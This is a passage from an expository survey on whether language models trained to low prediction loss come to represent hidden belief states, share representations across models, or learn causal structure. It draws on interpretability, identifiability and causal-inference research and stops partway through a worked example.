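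A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Each new letter moves the point according to Bayes' rule. The beliefs reached by all possible sequences form a fractal, an intricate pattern whose parts resemble the whole. A match with such a pattern would be unlikely to occur by chance.

To look for the fractal, Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations in the network's last layer for every possible sequence. They calculated the correct belief for each sequence and fitted a linear regression from activations to beliefs. The regression reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, on probabilities between 0 and 1.

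A regression with 64 inputs might find a pattern by chance, so they ran several controls. When they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the sequences and tested it on the rest, the error was about the same. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, and the regression's error fell along with the loss.

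Mess3 is a limited test because the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief exactly, so any network that predicts the next letter well already has the equivalent of the belief in its output. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. No single layer encoded these beliefs well, but a regression on all the layers together recovered them. The distances between the recovered beliefs agreed closely with the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and much less with differences in next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information that was not needed to predict the next bit but would help predict later ones.

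Perfect prediction does not require beliefs to be readable by linear regression. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the same task perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. The linear encoding is thus an empirical finding about trained networks and does not follow from the Refinement Lemma.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) found nearly the same geometry in LSTMs and two other kinds of recurrent network, so the finding is not specific to transformers. The regression fit untrained networks poorly, so it was not simply extracting the pattern from a large set of random activations.

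### Looking for beliefs in text

Nobody can write down the hidden states behind English, so there are no correct beliefs to compare with a language model's activations. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) solved this problem by adding a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. From these rules and Gemma's probabilities under each direction, Jerpelea could calculate exactly what an ideal reader would believe about the direction.

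Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents and fitted a linear probe to its activations. The probe predicted the ideal reader's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It identified the current direction for 57.7 percent of tokens, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal reader and 12.5 percent for random guessing.

Much of this fit does not depend on having learned the ring. A control network trained on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. Both networks could infer the current direction from its effects on recent words. Jerpelea attributes the difference of 0.08 to learning which directions follow each other. In support of this, the difference disappeared on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where learning the order cannot help.

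The network's average activations for the eight directions are stronger evidence that it had learned the ring. Jerpelea fitted a circle to these averages under all 2,520 possible orderings, and the true order fitted best. In the control networks, the true order ranked near the middle. The circle explained only 38 percent of the variation among the averages, perhaps because the hidden variable had little effect on the text.

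Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the larger model Gemma-2-9B for beliefs that researchers had not deliberately built in. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, to obtain groups of features. In 13 groups, the activations appeared to fill a triangle or tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four states would. Separate features that each cover part of such a shape can also produce it, so Levinson tested whether position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two tests, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

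Only one of the five also had a clear effect when Levinson edited the model's activations. This group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Its advantage in prediction held near the corners of the triangle but not in the middle, where a model should be when it is unsure which of the three applies. Levinson calls the results preliminary, and this group looks more like an encoding of categories than of uncertainty about them.

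### Causal states are not causes

A perfect predictor can represent "causal states" without representing causes in the usual sense. Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causality enters their theory "only in an extremely weak sense", which they take from the philosopher David Hume. In Hume's sense, one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. Shalizi and Crutchfield require only that the second follow with a fixed probability. By this standard, the barometer's low and high readings belong to different causal states, although the needle has no effect on the weather.

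A machine with no hidden bias could produce the same sequences as the switching coin. It stores one number, the probability of heads from the last column of the table, and uses it to draw the next result. It then reads the recorded result and updates the number by the rule above. Every sequence of heads and tails is exactly as likely from this machine as from the coin, so the same predictor is perfect for both.

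The two mechanisms respond differently to an intervention. Suppose someone overrides the first result and records a head. This does not change the coin's hidden bias, so the next toss is a head with probability 0.5. The machine reads the record and updates its number, so its next result is a head with probability 0.756. A perfect predictor given the record predicts 0.756 in both cases. We therefore cannot tell from zero excess loss whether past results influence later ones or only carry information about them.

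Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same sequences. *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models of classical stochastic processes* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) shows how to check whether two models generate the same sequences by converting both into a standard form that depends only on observable behaviour. A network that sees only the sequences can learn this standard form, but it has no evidence about which mechanism generated them.

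One source in the experiments by Riechers and colleagues emits four tokens with probabilities that a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate. An ordinary hidden Markov model, which moves between a fixed set of hidden states as Mess3 does, would need infinitely many states. The trained networks' activations matched the beliefs of an observer tracking the qubit, even though the training data were ordinary sequences of tokens. For another source, which no finite quantum system could generate, the activations matched the source's simplest description. The geometry in the networks reflected the most compact way to predict the sequences, and Riechers and colleagues state that this geometry depends only on the process, not on the model used to generate it.

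### When the excess loss is small but not zero

Real models never reach zero excess loss, and the last small part of it can hide a lot of structure. Consider predictors of the switching coin that remember only the most recent tosses and make the best possible use of them:

| Tosses remembered | Loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.162 |
| Last one | 0.556 | 0.024 |
| Last two | 0.537 | 0.006 |
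| Last three | 0.532 | 0.001 |
| All | 0.531 | 0 |

A predictor that uses only the last three tosses could be a lookup table with eight entries. It gives a head the same probability, 0.469, after HHHT and THHT, where the correct values are 0.480 and 0.429. These errors raise its loss by about 0.001 nats per toss. The lemma rules out this predictor when excess loss is exactly zero, but a measured loss could hardly rule it out.

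A network's design also limits how it can calculate beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, while a transformer's attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with smaller corrections for tokens further back.

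Applied to the switching coin, this method would add 0.32 for the latest head and 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256 for the one before. After two heads the belief would be 0.5 + 0.32 + 0.256 = 1.076, but a probability cannot exceed 1, and the correct value is 0.881. In the transformers, the part of the layer after attention adjusted these rough estimates towards the correct beliefs. If the hidden state changes often enough, the amounts added for past observations have to alternate between positive and negative. A single attention head cannot do this because its weights are never negative. Networks with one head predicted such sources less well, and adding a second head solved the problem.

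A network may also settle on an approximation of the correct beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The excess loss and the error in reading out the beliefs both kept falling, roughly as power laws. This is the most direct evidence that loss can fall along a scaling curve while the representation of a source's hidden states becomes steadily more accurate. The evidence is correlational, and only the length of training varied.

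In one run of 100 million steps, the error in the beliefs fell, rose and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts points out that a finite transformer cannot express the exact beliefs, so training may lead to a nearby representation that it can express. On the way there, the network could pass close to the correct beliefs and then move away, which would explain the temporary dip in error. Only one run was this long, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

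For text, the correct beliefs would need far more dimensions than a network has, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge. A network can use fewer dimensions by tracking each part of the source separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources so that each token encoded one output from every source. A joint belief about the five hidden states varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The transformers used about 11, although nothing in the tokens showed that there were five sources.

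The networks also tracked the parts separately when doing so made predictions worse. Another experiment replaced some of the real tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are real, so the beliefs about the five parts become linked and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still began with about ten dimensions. With a lot of noise, they added more dimensions later in training, but with 20 percent noise they stayed close to the separate form. Their loss had fallen a long way even though their activations left out connections that a perfect predictor would use.

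As with rare tasks, a correct inference in a long text may hardly change the average loss. If a model gives six suspects equal probability in a detective novel of 100,000 tokens, its loss on the culprit's name is ln 6 = 1.79 nats, which adds 0.000018 nats per token to the average.

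## Do models with similar loss form similar representations?

A perfect predictor must distinguish histories that lead to different futures, but it can encode them in many ways, so two networks with the same loss could have very different internal representations. If low-loss networks still tended towards one representation, that would suggest that the data determines it. Theorems support this convergence for models with identical probabilities, but give almost no support for it when the probabilities are only close. Experiments have found evidence both for and against it.

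### Models with identical probabilities

The last step of a language model is the softmax, a function that turns a score for each token into probabilities that add up to 1. Let f(x) be the list of M activations in the last layer after a text x. Each token y has its own list of M weights, g(y), which we can call its output vector. The score of y is f(x) · g(y), the sum of the products of matching entries, and its probability is:

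q(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out how far the probabilities determine f. For any two tokens A and B, dividing one probability by the other removes the sum, and taking logarithms gives:

ln q(A | x) − ln q(B | x) = f(x) · (g(A) − g(B))

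Now suppose that a second model, with activations f′ and output vectors g′, gives the same probabilities after every text. The left side is then the same for both models, so:

f(x) · (g(A) − g(B)) = f′(x) · (g′(A) − g′(B))

Each pair of tokens supplies one equation of this kind. With M suitable pairs, we can write the differences between output vectors as the columns of two square matrices, L and L′, and solve for f:

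f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x)

The matrix multiplying f′(x) is the same for every text, so a single linear map turns the second model's last-layer activations into the first model's.

For example, suppose a model has two activations and the output vectors (0, 0) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 1) for C. If a text produces the activations (0.693, 1.099), the probabilities of A, B and C are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A second model with the output vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) can match these probabilities only with the activations (−0.405, 1.099). Its first activation is the first model's first activation minus the second, and its second activation is the same. This relation holds for every other text on which the models' probabilities match.

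The proof requires L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. The vocabulary must have at least M + 1 tokens, and the differences between their output vectors must span all M dimensions. Large vocabularies make this plausible. For example, GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has 768 activations in the last layer.

If a linear probe can read a quantity such as a belief state from one model's last layer, another linear probe can read it equally well from the other model's last layer. But the map between the two layers can mix all the coordinates, so the theorem doesn't show that any single activation has a particular meaning. It also doesn't apply to earlier layers.

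Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two models' activations that are most correlated. The average correlation is 1 if the activations are linear maps of each other and 0 if they have no linear relation. Across models, the last layers were more alike than any of three earlier layers, as the theory would suggest, although the four models do not assign identical probabilities. In a separate image experiment, networks became more alike with more training, more data and wider hidden layers.

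*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed the diversity condition and allowed the two models to have different widths. Suppose a model has three last-layer activations, but the differences between its output vectors all lie in a plane. The part of the activations perpendicular to that plane doesn't affect any probability, so it can vary freely between models. Only the part that affects the output has to be a linear map of its counterpart in the other model.

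This explains why some regular patterns recur across language models. In many models, the step from the output vector of "easy" to that of "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that the steps are parallel, in the part that affects the output, exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is a fixed multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest", whatever text comes before. Whether a model has the pattern therefore depends only on the probabilities it assigns. Under similar conditions, the same is true of the information that linear probes can extract. The proofs don't depend on how the text was produced, so they would apply equally to random strings of characters.

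Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why trained models may not reach identical probabilities. A model's width limits the distributions it can express, and a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, although some sequences never occur in real text.

### Models with nearly identical probabilities

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the guarantee no longer holds when the models' distributions differ slightly. For any nonzero divergence, however small, there are two models at least that close whose last-layer activations are far from linearly related.

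Their construction works with as few as four tokens. Give the output vectors a length of 10 and point A north, B east, C south and D west. After a text that A should follow, the activations are a vector of length 1 pointing north, and the other three cases work the same way. The token in the direction of the activations then has a score of 10, the two at right angles have 0, and the opposite one has −10. In the second model, B and C trade places, and the activations of the texts they follow move with them. After a text that calls for A, the two models give these probabilities:

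| Token | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99991 | 0.99991 |
| B | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |
| C | 0.000000002 | 0.000045 |
| D | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The divergence between the two models' predictions is 0.00045 nats after each of the four kinds of text. Yet no linear map turns the first model's activations into the second's. The activations for B and D point in opposite directions in the first model but are at right angles in the second, and a linear map would keep them opposite. Doubling the length of the output vectors cuts the divergence to 0.00000004 nats without changing the activations.

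Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair. As they lengthened the output vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

The divergence multiplies each difference in log-probability by the token's probability, so differences on very unlikely tokens barely affect it. But the proof for identical models uses the log-probabilities of both likely and unlikely tokens, and the log-probability of B differs by 10 between the two models. In real text, several continuations are often plausible, which constrains the representation more than this example does. Still, most of a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is implausible after any given text.

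Nielsen and colleagues also found rearranged representations in practice. They trained image classifiers with two last-layer activations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. In one network, the activations for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another, they lay between those for cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This pair shows that similar loss does not guarantee similar representations. However, the networks made different mistakes equally often, and the divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, so they do not illustrate the theorem.

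In other experiments, on artificial data, wider networks were more similar to each other in both their predicted probabilities and their representations. Larger networks may therefore tend to be similar in ways that the loss does not require.

A later paper looks for a condition that restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that two models have nearly linearly related activations if their scores are close enough for all tokens, likely or not. A small divergence ensures this only if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ, and then only weakly:

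squared difference in scores ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × divergence

The left side adds up the squared differences over all tokens and averages over texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a minimum probability τ of one in a billion, a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the typical difference per token to about 590. This limit is not useful, because the minimum probability alone already keeps the difference below 21. The paper also shows that the factor 1/τ cannot be improved by much.

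The practical test was distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher classified pictures of birds into 33 classes, and its activations also encoded an attribute such as the colour of the crest. Some students minimised the divergence from the teacher's probabilities, and others minimised the difference in scores:

| Network | Class correct | Attribute correct, by linear probe | Correlation with teacher |
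|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on scores | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give 3 percent accuracy. The first student matched the teacher's performance on the task but lost nearly all the other information that a linear probe could recover. Part of the gap may come from how well the training worked, because the students trained on scores also ended up with the smaller divergence. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried this with language models. They point to reports of linearly similar representations in networks trained on the ordinary loss, and suggest that something else, such as the early phase of training, may cause the similarity.

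### Rules that matter for one token in a million

The loss also gives little weight to texts that seldom occur, as in the cases of the rare ordering task and the detective novel. Suppose that a rule matters for one token in a million, and that a model without it loses 5 nats on each of those tokens. This is the cost of giving the right token a probability of 0.7 percent instead of near certainty. The average loss rises by:

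5 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.000005 nats per token

According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, adding 12 million parameters (0.02 percent) to a model with 70 billion would lower its loss as much as learning the rule would. The difference is also too small to measure on an ordinary test. In a test text of ten million tokens, about ten depend on the rule. If two models' losses on a single token typically differ by 0.5 nats for unrelated reasons, chance shifts the gap between their average losses by about 0.5/√10,000,000 = 0.00016 nats, about 30 times the effect of the rule.

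Even 2,000 such rules add up to only 0.01 nats. If one model learned all of them while another became slightly better at predicting punctuation, the two could have the same loss. A test made up of the rare cases would distinguish them, since one model's loss would be 5 nats per question and the other's almost zero. But whoever writes that test has to know which rules to look for.

### Equal pretraining loss, unequal usefulness

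Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared language models whose loss was close to the lowest possible value. They generated the training text themselves, so they could calculate its true probabilities and entropy. One source was a random grammar that builds sentences as trees. The models predicted one hidden word per sentence from the words on both sides. This task differs from next-token prediction but uses the same kind of loss.

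After training, Liu and colleagues froze the networks and fitted linear probes to their activations. The probes had to identify the grammatical category at a certain position in the tree, which the training text does not show. The table compares three cases for the grammar. The second is a network trained with an additional objective meant to make its activations less useful, and the third is a hypothetical network whose activations are the correct probabilities.

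| Network | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The entropy of the text is 3.196 nats, so the hypothetical network has no excess loss, but its activations are the least useful of the three. The ordinary network evidently represented information about the sentence beyond the probabilities of the hidden word.

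Usefulness also varied among models that had not been deliberately sabotaged. Models with more than 9 million parameters all had nearly the same loss on the grammar, but probe accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 percent as model size increased. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

A simple language of brackets shows how this can happen. Every sentence has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the network has to fill in one that is hidden. It can do this by counting. If the visible brackets include one more closing bracket than opening ones, the hidden one must be an opening bracket. Two neurons are enough for this, and they can also count the imbalance in strings that break the rule. A network whose neurons have no particular connection to counting can also reach zero loss, by combining many neurons with random weights so that its answers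 are right for every legal sentence.

Liu and colleagues argue that training favours the first kind of network. The random noise in each training step keeps moving the parameters among solutions with equal loss, and they tend to settle where small changes raise the loss least. In the bracket language, the solution least sensitive to such changes is the one that counts brackets. In the larger experiments, less sensitive networks also had more useful activations. On this account, a representation's quality depends partly on the training method, in a way that the loss does not measure.

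These results are consistent with the theorem on identical probabilities, which applies where models' predictions match. Liu's networks had to predict only the hidden word, but the probes used the activations at every position in the sentence. A next-token model is scored on its prediction at every position, so its last layer has less freedom. The texts were also far simpler than real ones, and Liu and colleagues could not get models of real text close enough to the minimum loss to repeat the test.

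### One picture from two differently organised networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Every neuron also returns a number for each pixel, so the researchers could draw each neuron's activity as a picture and see how the network builds up its output.

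One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and the software varied the networks behind them to produce the next set. After many rounds, one line of pictures had become a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in regular layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, until it drew what looked like exactly the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method of reducing error in small steps.

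The two networks were very different inside. In the bred network, the left and right halves were symmetrical from early layers on, and separate neurons handled the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth wider or make one eye wink. The trained network had no symmetry before its final layer, and changing any one weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Looking at combinations of neurons revealed no hidden order. Two other pictures gave similar results.

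Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that the path of training affects which kind of organisation forms. In the line of bred pictures, symmetry appeared long before the skull did, and later pictures inherited it, whereas gradient descent trained the network on the finished image from the start. In an earlier experiment that supports this, the breeding software produced larger and less efficient networks when it had to reach a fixed target picture without people choosing which pictures to breed.

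This experiment has only a limited bearing on language models. The networks are tiny, have no softmax, and learn one picture whose every pixel is in the training data. A language model learns from trillions of tokens, and having so many examples might make it easier to find an economical rule that covers many cases. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing it by training networks on many skulls. The experiment does show that two networks can produce identical outputs on all possible inputs while being organised very differently inside.

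The evidence for language models is only indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used separate procedures for what should be one skill. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, but it might still have separate procedures that all work.

### Evidence that representations converge

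*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes the opposite, that neural networks with different designs and training data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis as the idea that pictures, text and sounds are all partial views of the same world, and that better models come to represent that world itself.

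Different models have different activations, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each model treats as similar. For every input, they find the k inputs with the closest activations in each model and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. To compare a language model with a vision model, they give the language model captions and the vision model the matching pictures.

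Across several families, language models that predicted web text better, measured in bits per byte, had higher similarity scores with vision models. This is the most direct evidence that a lower loss goes with a more widely shared representation. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also had more similar representations. But the scores between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Unrelated lists of ten neighbours from 1,000 inputs would overlap by about 0.01, so the agreement is above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues also found much less convergence with standard linear measures, so the result depends on the choice of measure.

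*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the size of a network can inflate similarity scores. Linear regression has the same problem. A regression that predicts one random quantity from 100 others over 1,000 inputs explains about 10 percent of its variance by chance. With 500 others, it explains about 50 percent. Wider networks can therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Deeper networks can also score higher, because they have more pairs of layers in which to find a good match.

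Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling one network's inputs, so that any remaining similarity must be accidental, and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in the overall arrangement of activations largely disappeared. Inputs still had similar nearest neighbours in different models, including between vision and language models, but the distances between inputs did not match.

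*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that these two groups of measures differ both in scale and in what they compare. One group compares distances across the whole arrangement, while the other compares the identity of neighbours in small neighbourhoods. It is therefore unclear which difference explains why only one trend survived.

The pattern fits the theory of nearly identical models. In the four-token example, both models keep texts with the same next token together but arrange the groups differently around the compass. A comparison of nearest neighbours would therefore find strong agreement, while a linear comparison would not. Whether this also explains the pattern in large models is an open question.

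### Scale and the geometry of reasoning

If lower loss steadily made models' representations converge, we might expect scale to change their activations similarly across subjects. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on more than 25,000 written-out chains of reasoning. It mainly measured how many independent directions were needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in the last-layer activations. For code, the clearest change was in a clustering score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are well separated.

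| Subject | Measure | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Directions | 501 | 274 |
| Science | Directions | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | Directions | 501 | 501 |
| Code | Clustering score | 0.13 | 0.42 |

In law, the larger model's chains of reasoning also moved in more similar directions from start to finish, with an average similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.72 for the smaller model. Anderson concludes that scale reorganises reasoning in some subjects and leaves its geometry unchanged in others.

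A comparison of two models is weak evidence about scale. These two also differ in more than size, since they come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and both had further training after pretraining. The number 501 appears three times in the table and may be the highest value the method could record. If so, the activations for mathematics could have changed without changing the measured value.

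Anderson also reports that successive steps through the activations tend to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.4 in all subjects and both models, and interprets this as a built-in oscillation. But successive steps between unrelated points have an average cosine of about −0.5, because each point is the end of one step and the start of the next. The value of −0.4 may therefore show little more than that activations vary a lot from token to token.

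The study does show why a single trend in similarity could be misleading. Similarity averaged over all kinds of text could rise even if representations changed in only one subject.

### Agreement between models and agreement with causes

Even complete agreement between models would not show that they represent causes. Two networks could agree only because they were trained on the same barometer diary. Their probabilities could be identical, so that their last layers are linear maps of each other, yet both would still overestimate the chance of a storm after someone pushed the needle down by hand.

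Agreement between a language model and a vision model is somewhat better evidence, because an error caused by writers' habits should not appear in a model trained on photographs. But text and photographs share many correlations. For example, low barometer readings appear alongside dark skies in both, so both kinds of model may treat them as similar without representing what causes what.

Several philosophical criticisms of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis concern this step from agreement between models to claims about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models come to resemble each other but argues that there is no reason to conclude they are approaching an underlying truth. In the Platonic hypothesis, that truth is a probability distribution over events in the world. Representations could not converge to this distribution because it is not itself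 a representation.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the hypothesis to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to two different things, it could represent the first, the second, or "one or the other". In the diary, an activation that is high whenever the pressure is low is also high whenever the needle is low. Similarity measures compare how activations vary across inputs, so they cannot show whether the activation represents the pressure or the needle, even if a hundred networks share it.

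In a related discussion of fractured representations, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still give different predictions about interventions. Two representations can also look very different and give the same predictions about interventions. One network might store air pressure in a single activation, while another might spread it over a hundred in a complicated code. They would score low on most measures of similarity, yet both could correctly predict that pushing a barometer's needle does not cause a storm.

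## Can a model learn causes from prediction alone?

Training a model to predict can teach it about interventions only if the data or an assumption built into the model carries information about them. A passive record of a system usually carries too little of this information. Text is harder to classify as passive, because people write about their experiments as well as their observations.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

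Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers how often things occur together, doing covers the effects of interventions, and imagining covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened if something had been different.

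A structural causal model can be used to answer all three kinds of question. It consists of observed variables, background factors with known probabilities, and an equation for each observed variable that determines its value from the background factors and the other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the levels with a drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and 95 percent of these also have high blood pressure, which nobody else has. Doctors give the drug to 90 percent of patients with high blood pressure and 10 percent of the rest. All resistant patients survive if they take the drug, and all others die. Without it, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. The model then gives these answers:

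| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What share of treated patients survive? | 74.1% |
| Seeing | What share of untreated patients survive? | 32.0% |
| Doing | What share would survive if everyone took the drug? | 25% |
| Doing | What share would survive if nobody took it? | 40% |
| Imagining | Of the untreated patients who died, what share would the drug have saved? | 2.2% |
| Imagining | Of the untreated patients who survived, what share would have survived with the drug too? | 10.8% |

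Treated patients do better because doctors mostly treat the resistant ones, yet giving everyone the drug would cause more deaths. A randomised trial would measure the 25 and 40 percent figures, but no trial could measure the last two figures directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who died untreated.

A model trained to predict survival from treatment in these records would reach its lowest loss by giving treated patients a 74.1 percent chance of survival. That figure would be almost three times too high as a prediction of the survival rate if everyone were treated.

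### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the level above. Here, "almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

Observations alone never determine the effects of interventions in a system with correlated variables. For any such system, we can construct another that produces the same observations, but in which a single hidden factor sets every observed variable and none of them affects the others. In the constructed system, intervening on one variable changes none of the others. More data of the same kind or more computing power would not show which system produced the observations.

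A lack of correlation doesn't reliably show a lack of causation either. In another of their examples, treatment and recovery are two independent coin flips, so treatment has no effect. In a second system, all four combinations of treatment and recovery are just as common as in the first, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 percent. A hidden factor that influences both who gets treated and who recovers exactly cancels out the benefit in the data.

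The theorem covers systems with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it does not show that learning causes from passive data is impossible in general, because assumptions can supply what the data lacks. One common assumption, faithfulness, is that causal influences do not cancel out exactly, which would rule out the masked benefit. Under this assumption, researchers can often recover parts of a causal graph from passive data.

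Assumptions can also rescue the drug example. Suppose the records include resistance, and that we know nothing else influences both treatment and survival. We can then take the survival rates within each group and weight them by the size of the group:

everyone treated: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25

nobody treated: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40

These answers are correct, and we calculated them from passive data. But we cannot confirm from the records that resistance is the only shared influence, so we need another source for that knowledge.

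### Two variables and three mechanisms

The smallest example needs only two variables. Let X be 1 half the time, and let Y equal X with probability 0.8. A model that predicts X and then Y has a lowest possible loss of:

ln 2 + (−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.6931 + 0.5004 = 1.1935 nats per pair

Perhaps X is a coin flip and Y usually copies it. It could also be that Y is the coin flip and X usually copies Y. A third possibility is a hidden coin that X and Y each copy with probability 0.887. All three mechanisms produce the same pairs equally often, but interventions have different effects:

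| Mechanism | Lowest loss (nats) | Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.1935 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 1.1935 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden coin causes both | 1.1935 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Predicting Y before X gives the same total loss, so changing the order in which a model reads the variables does not help either. A larger network would get closer to 1.1935 but would still have no evidence about which row describes the source of its data.

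*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the direction of causation can be found from such data only if the process satisfies further assumptions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) mentions one set of assumptions that suits measurements of altitude and temperature. If the effect is linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve, a standard method can determine that altitude influences temperature and not the reverse. In the table above, X and Y are symmetrical, so such a method could not determine the direction.

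### Recovering the causal variables themselves

In these examples, the variables were already separate columns in a table. A network that receives pixels or words has to find variables such as air pressure for itself. Causal representation learning studies when data makes this possible. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that exact recovery is generally impossible without assumptions, because both the variables and the process that turns them into observations are hidden. The usual goal is to recover each variable without necessarily recovering its name or scale, so temperature could be recovered as an unlabelled quantity in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. A weaker goal is to separate groups of variables without separating the members of each group.

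Passive data is not enough for the usual goal, even when the causes are independent. Suppose that Z₁ and Z₂ are independent causes that each follow a standard bell curve, and define:

A = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

B = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

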